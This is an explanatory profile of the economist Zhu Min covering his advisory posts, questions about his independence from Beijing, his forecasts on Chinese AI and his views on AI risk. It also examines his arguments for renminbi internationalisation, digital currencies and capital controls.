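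By 2021 Zhu was also serving outside his advisory roles, as an envoy for financial and professional services in China's official dialogue with Britain. He worked on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade projects abroad. Tsinghua still listed this post in 2024, but it does not appear in the Forum's 2026 biography.

In 2021 he also sat on the *Lancet* medical journal's commission on COVID-19, a G20 panel on paying for global public goods, and a United Nations advisory board on economic matters. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, lists him as a former member of its 21st Century Council. It also lists him as vice chairman of the China Institute for Innovation & Development Strategy, but gives no date for that post.

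### How independent is he?

Yan Liu, the IMF's deputy general counsel, told Sender that Zhu is "first of all an international civil servant". Another former colleague said he "understood two worlds and spoke two languages". These are friends' opinions, but the order of his appointments gives them some support. According to the Fudan Development Institute, he was already on the World Economic Forum's board and a trustee of Princeton in January 2016, while he was still at the IMF. His Western connections therefore came before the committees he joined after returning to China, or at least independently of them.

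Board seats are weak evidence of independence, though. A trustee helps oversee an institution but does not have to agree with its research or with the other trustees. The Peterson Institute may well want Zhu on its board because he has access in Beijing.

Sender suggests that people in the West may see Zhu as "a spokesperson for Beijing", and that being balanced may put him out of step with policy in China.

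The clearest evidence for the first is his job as envoy to Britain, where he did represent the government. His public campaign for the renminbi also fits official aims. In 2014 the PBOC was already hiring outside experts, including Ma Jun, to promote wider use of the currency. In May 2026 Zhu told a reporter from China Daily, a state newspaper, that "a strong renminbi represents the needs of Global South countries" (Wang 2026, *Stronger RMB seen stabilizing currency system*). He had made a similar case in March at the China Development Forum, which a State Council research centre organises.

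But Zhu could agree with the government without taking instructions from it. He was already pushing for the renminbi at the IMF, and plenty of economists outside China also think the world relies too heavily on the dollar. At his June seminar, Gao Haihong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned that no real substitute for the dollar had emerged, and Peng Wensheng, chief economist at the investment bank CICC, argued that China need not fully open its capital account to promote its currency. Zhu allowed disagreement about how, and how quickly, China should pursue a strong renminbi, though the title of the series left less room to ask whether it should want one at all.

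The idea that Zhu is out of step at home looks weaker now than when Sender wrote in 2024. One former IMF official told her that Zhu "represents the way things worked in China's boom time", when growth and reform came first and Beijing wanted to integrate with the world. The change of title at CCIEE might fit that description. Yet since then he has joined the expert committee for the new Five-Year Plan, and the central bank's governor has chaired his lecture. An adviser Beijing had sidelined would be unlikely to get that audience. He may have kept his access partly because of his manner. The same official called Zhou Xiaochuan, the former central bank governor, an "aggressive reformer" and Zhu a "team player" who "took a softer approach".

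That softness makes it hard to know what he thinks when he disagrees. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes "narrowing discursive conditions" for Chinese think tanks but still recommends that foreigners talk to them, as long as they understand the think tanks' place in the system. That advice seems about right for Zhu too. His public remarks are worth listening to as those of a well-connected economist, but his silence on a subject is not evidence that he agrees with the government.

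A better test would be a question on which the IMF and Beijing openly disagree. Sender names two such questions, China's part in restructuring other countries' debts and the IMF's criticism of Chinese economic policy, but does not report Zhu's position on either.

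## What does he say about artificial intelligence and the future of money?

In his best-known remark about AI, Zhu predicted that China would see more than 100 "DeepSeek-like breakthroughs" within eighteen months. He was speaking on 24 June 2025 at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shocked the technology industry that January with a powerful, low-cost model. According to Bloomberg's *China on cusp of seeing over 100 DeepSeeks, ex-top official says*, Zhu expected the new software products to "fundamentally change" the Chinese economy.

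### A hundred DeepSeeks

The famous phrase is Bloomberg's paraphrase. The closest direct quotation comes from later that week, in Ouyang (2025), *Tech advances to drive growth*, where Zhu says "I imagine we'll see a hundred DeepSeek-type software (products)", this time within 24 months. Fan (2025), *Nation in vanguard of global AI advances*, reports a milder claim from the first day, that China would make great strides in applying AI over "the next 18 months to two years". The deadline is therefore either late December 2026 or June 2027. The round number and the "I imagine" suggest that Zhu was giving an impression rather than a worked-out estimate.

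His reasons were China's many engineers, its huge consumer market and its supportive government. He told the Tianjin audience that China now published more academic papers on AI than the United States, and that more and more of them dealt with industrial uses. Trivium China's *Zhu Min says data policy is an advantage for Chinese AI* (2025) highlighted another reason, the government's rules on data. At the same meeting he said that China had "Huawei for computing power, and DeepSeek for software", according to the World Economic Forum's *Day 3 at ‘Summer Davos’ 2025* (2025).

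Most of these are good reasons to expect AI to spread quickly through Chinese industry, but weaker reasons to expect a hundred advances on the scale of DeepSeek's. Computing power is the most doubtful item, because Washington was blocking sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Huawei was the substitute. The consumer market is also less of an advantage than its size suggests, because a population of 1.4 billion gives a software company plenty of users, but they may not pay much. Huang Yiping, an adviser to China's central bank, said in Tianjin that weak consumption was still a big challenge, and the economist Jin Keyu warned that China would never be rich "unless it becomes a big consumer country".

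Whether the forecast has come true depends on what counts as fulfilling it. DeepSeek became famous for a cheap model that came close to the best in the world, and Chinese companies have kept making such models. By July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn enough attention that Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* discussed it alongside a speech by Xi Jinping. On 3 December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led an independent ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American models are still some months ahead.

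But probably about a dozen Chinese companies train models at this level, so by that measure Zhu's forecast will fall far short. Counting every new version of every model would bring the total much closer to a hundred, but that would treat every release as a breakthrough.

The phrase "over 100 DeepSeeks" in Bloomberg's headline could also mean a hundred new companies, but that has not happened either. China may well have gained a hundred AI start-ups since June 2025, but far fewer than a hundred of them have done what DeepSeek did. Moonshot, the most obvious candidate, was already in business when Zhu spoke.

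Zhu most likely meant software products that many people or factories use, since he spoke of products and nearly all his reasons concern applications. If so, he is probably right, because a hundred useful AI products is not many for an economy of China's size. But the forecast may already have been true when he made it. Nobody has defined how many users a product needs to count as "DeepSeek-like", so two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

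### The dialogue with Zhang Yaqin

Zhu discussed the subject again on 30 September 2025, in a public conversation at Tsinghua with Zhang Yaqin, who heads the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. Tsinghua PBCSF published two English summaries, *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025) and *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the “AI+” Era* (2025). They differ slightly, including in their accounts of what Zhu said about safety.

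Zhang made most of the technical claims. He expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to take about four years to arrive for work with information, ten for the physical world and fifteen to twenty for biology. He also said AI was spreading into one industry after another. Zhu summed this up as a move from growth along a curve to diffusion across a surface. He seems to have meant that AI had gone from being one fast-growing sector to changing many sectors at once.

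That is the idea behind "AI+", the Chinese government's programme for using AI throughout the economy. Zhu had told the state broadcaster a few days earlier that it would have a fundamental effect on China's economy, according to CGTN's *China's 'AI+' model key to future economic growth* (2025). At Tsinghua he went further and said China already led the world in industrial uses of AI and in "vertical" models, which developers build for a single field. He partly credited the release of public data and the "Twenty Measures on Data", government policies on using and selling data.

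Neither summary includes a measurement to support this lead. Zhu had cited the number of academic papers in June, but that measures how much researchers write and is weak evidence of what factories do. Others agree that China puts more emphasis on applications. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, said in Tianjin that Chinese companies cared less about training the next frontier model than about productivity and costs. But that emphasis does not show that China is ahead. Zhang Yaqin, who was more careful than Zhu, thought China had found its own methods for working with open models and limited computing power, but said it still lagged in computing infrastructure.

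Zhu expected future competition to depend on business models and on the choice between open and closed AI. A company with an open model lets others download and adapt it, so it has to make money from something else, while a company with a closed model sells access to it. Zhang replied that both kinds would coexist for a long time. He noted that some American companies already charged by the token (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and he thought Chinese companies were more likely to earn their money from applications. The summaries do not record whether Zhu expected open or closed models to win.

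Zhang was optimistic about AI safety. He argued that people define the algorithms, and that earlier industrial revolutions had brought short-term trouble and long-term gains. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers design a large model's training but do not specify what it learns.

In both summaries, Zhu says that AI should serve the public good, and that people's ability to keep up with technology and keep their moral integrity is the foundation for dealing with the risks. Only one summary has him echoing Zhang's confidence that people can control AI and adding that they must "remain vigilant about risks". Few people would disagree with any of this. He named no particular danger and did not say who should address the risks or how.

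According to the first summary, Zhu and Zhang also agreed that the "alignment" of humans and AI is a critical issue. AI researchers use that word for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. But Zhu and Zhang were discussing how much faster AI develops than people do, and the second summary describes the issue as how humans and AI can "adapt to each other". It would therefore be wrong to quote this as Zhu's view on the technical problem.

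He advised the students to use large models to build their own ways of thinking. He said people had to turn from "carriers of knowledge" into carriers of "thought and wisdom".

### Jobs, regulation and risk in 2026

In January 2026 Zhu was still talking mainly about opportunity. CGTN's *China offering certainty to the world* (2026) reports that he named AI among the priorities of China's new Five-Year Plan and said these priorities were attracting foreign companies seeking stability. He sits on the plan's expert committee, so he was not a neutral judge of its appeal.

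His most specific remarks on the risks come from a forum in Chengdu on 18 May 2026, where he chaired a discussion with Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Masaaki Shirakawa, a former governor of the Bank of Japan. The English transcript in EqualOcean's *Survival Rules for Turbulent Times* reads like a machine translation, so his exact words are uncertain. He also spent much of the discussion summarising what his guests had said.

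When an audience member asked about AI and unemployment, Zhu said that AI would create new jobs as well as replace old ones, that workers could retrain, and that everyone would have to learn to work alongside machines. He credited the point about new jobs to both guests, but neither had quite made it. Shirakawa had said that AI would reduce the demand for labour, which suited Japan because its population is shrinking. Spence had agreed that ageing might solve part of the problem and had warned against using AI too much. Zhu's optimism about new jobs seems to be his own. He did not say how many jobs would go, how quickly new ones would come, or who would pay for the retraining.

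He was more direct about finance, saying that banks and insurers already used AI widely while "the regulatory system has not developed accordingly". He named the speed of AI's development and its scale as sources of risk, and said autonomous AI, which acts without a person approving each step, might be dangerous too. Bank supervisors have reason to worry about this, because automated systems can make many bad decisions before anyone notices. Zhu used to run risk management at a large bank and could probably have said much more about it, but he put the question to his guests instead.

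He also called on governments to "guide and shape" AI, and wanted researchers, companies and the public to help set up protections, but he did not say what those protections should be. He said even less about international rules. Spence called the talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump on AI standards "the most important thing". After both guests had spoken, Zhu urged the audience to stay positive and optimistic.

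Zhu talked about risk more in May 2026, after audience members asked about it, than in June 2025. He has not publicly proposed a test for dangerous models or a rule for companies, or said where a government should draw a line. He advises China's internet regulator and may be more specific in private, but in public he talks about AI as an economist interested in productivity. Spence was more cautious than Zhu even about productivity. He thought AI could raise it a great deal, but said it "remains a question mark" how far this would offset high debt and weak growth.

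### The case for a stronger renminbi

Zhu has put far more detailed work into the renminbi. His argument starts from a mismatch, which he set out for Wang in May 2026 with these figures:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world GDP | 24.5% | 16.6% |
| Share of world goods exports | about 9% | 14.4% |
| Currency's share of global reserves | 58% | 2.4% |

He called this gap "the core driving force for renminbi internationalization", meaning wider use of the currency abroad. But his own table casts doubt on this, because if exports decided which currency central banks held, the dollar would have lost its place long ago. Djoomart Otorbaev, a former prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, gave Wang a better explanation. He said countries accept dollars because they provide stable liquidity in a crisis, but that the use of finance as a weapon had badly damaged trust in the dollar.

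Zhu had presented a plan in March at the China Development Forum in Beijing. China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on Financial Innovation for High-Quality Development* (2026) records five steps:

1. Use the renminbi more in trade, above all with developing countries and those in the Belt and Road Initiative.
2. Adjust economic policy so that companies in Chinese-led supply chains pay and borrow across borders in renminbi.
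3. Build up bond markets, and derivatives based on renminbi interest rates, so that foreign holders of the currency have something to invest in.
4. Expand the offshore market in Hong Kong, with its own pool of renminbi and its own bonds and derivatives.
5. Use the digital renminbi, the central bank's electronic money, for payments abroad.

The steps about markets probably matter most. An exporter in Brazil may agree to take renminbi for soybeans, but if she cannot invest the money safely or protect herself against a fall in the exchange rate, she will want to swap it for dollars the same day.

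Securities Times lists four benefits to China that Zhu described in September at a Tsinghua forum for chief economists. China could buy energy, materials and technology around the world in its own money, at lower cost. It would have more say over the prices of commodities and key equipment. Its companies could hedge more easily against changes in exchange and interest rates. And a payment network under Chinese control would keep the economy running in "extreme scenarios", which presumably include American financial sanctions.

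All four benefits go to China. Foreign governments have less reason to care about China's bargaining power over commodity prices, and some of them sell commodities. A network under Chinese control would protect them from Washington but make them dependent on Beijing.

Zhu discussed the renminbi's use abroad in an article for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Sina republished the article on 28 October. He argued that the world needed another stable currency and that China had the economic size, payment system and banks to supply one. He repeated most of the March plan and added that China, as a major importer of oil, gas and minerals, should support pricing and paying for commodities in renminbi.

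Some of his figures make the renminbi look more widely used internationally than it is. It now accounts for more than 60 percent of China's own cross-border payments and receipts, up from 20 percent, but that figure excludes payments between other countries. Zhu acknowledged that use abroad was still fairly low. He also cited its 8.5 percent share of global currency trading. Those shares add up to 200 percent because each trade involves two currencies, so the renminbi is on one side of about one trade in twelve. Its weight in the SDR basket, now 12.28 percent, partly reflects China's exports. Its share of international payments through the SWIFT network was 3.1 percent in March 2026.

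### Stablecoins, and AI that pays

In the September speech, Zhu put digital money at the centre of what he had come to see as a contest between more than ordinary currencies, starting with dollar stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token that a private company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. To keep the promise, the company holds reserves, often in short-term American government debt. Zhu said stablecoin issuers had become the equivalent of the eleventh-largest holder of that debt. In his view, the United States had in effect built a worldwide sales network for "digital Treasury bills".

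He thought Europe was taking a defensive approach, with strict regulation, a group of nine banks and a shared digital wallet called Wero. He argued that China had made the biggest advance. Its digital renminbi had begun as a replacement for cash but now paid interest and came under reserve rules, which made it more like a bank deposit and let it support lending.

Zhu may be right about the design, but a better design does not bring in users by itself. Dollar stablecoins spread because people abroad already wanted dollars. JRJ reports that Zhu said in the same speech that market demand for the dollar is weakening, yet he also argued that stablecoins bring in new buyers of American debt and prolong the dollar's dominance. Both could be true if the new buyers only partly replace the old ones, but then the dollar's decline would be slower than the speech implied.

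In a card payment today, a person decides to pay, a bank checks the account and authorises the payment, and the institutions involved clear it by working out who owes what to whom. Zhu said AI was entering all three stages and could change how monetary systems operate, which platforms people use to access them, and why people trust them.

He did not explain the mechanism in detail. If a company told an AI agent to buy parts from abroad, for example, the agent would compare suppliers, pick one and pay, and might also choose the currency and payment network. Whoever built the agent or ran its platform could then influence a choice that the company's finance department used to make. Bill Winters, the head of Standard Chartered, had described something similar on Zhu's panel in March. He expected blockchains to help this kind of "agentic commerce" because programmers can write the payment into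 the contract.

This could help the renminbi if Chinese platforms become popular abroad and use it by default. But AI could just as easily strengthen the dollar's lead, because an agent told to find the cheapest and safest way to pay would often choose the currency with the most buyers and sellers, which is still the dollar.

### The problem of capital controls

The main objection to Zhu's plan, which predates this technology, is that China limits how much money people and companies can move in and out of the country for investment. Foreign investors who hold renminbi assets have to consider whether they will be able to sell them and take the money out, especially in a crisis, when they would most want to and Beijing would have the strongest reason to stop them.

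Shirakawa put the point to Zhu in Chengdu, calling free convertibility "a crucial link" that China had not fully achieved. He expected no major change in the foreseeable future. One reason he gave was that people use the dollar, like a common language, because everyone else does. EqualOcean's summary of the event lists the dollar's continued dominance among Zhu's core views, although in the discussion Shirakawa argued that it would continue, just after Zhu had spoken of "a fundamental change". At the Forum's 2026 summer meeting in Dalian, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations also raised capital controls but saw "huge potential" for the renminbi in commodity trading, according to *Day 1 at Summer Davos 2026* (Feingold, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026).

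Zhu answered Shirakawa by pointing to China's swap lines, which he said had grown in size and now covered more currencies. Under these agreements, the PBOC lends renminbi to another central bank in exchange for that country's currency. This helps in an emergency, because the central bank can keep its importers paying Chinese suppliers when money is short, but it doesn't help a pension fund that wants to sell Chinese bonds and bring the proceeds home.

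Zhu came closer to an answer in the October article, where he wrote that China should open up its institutions steadily and "further improve the capital management framework". That means opening gradually while keeping some controls, but he gave no timetable and did not say which limits should be lifted first. China has reasons to be careful, since a sudden opening could let savings rush out of the country and destabilize its banks.

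His plans for Hong Kong are probably his best reply. Foreigners can hold, lend and hedge renminbi there without waiting for the mainland to open fully. But China sells more to the world than it buys, so trade alone tends to bring renminbi back to the mainland. To supply Hong Kong, Chinese lenders and investors would have to send it out again, and the capital controls apply to those flows too.
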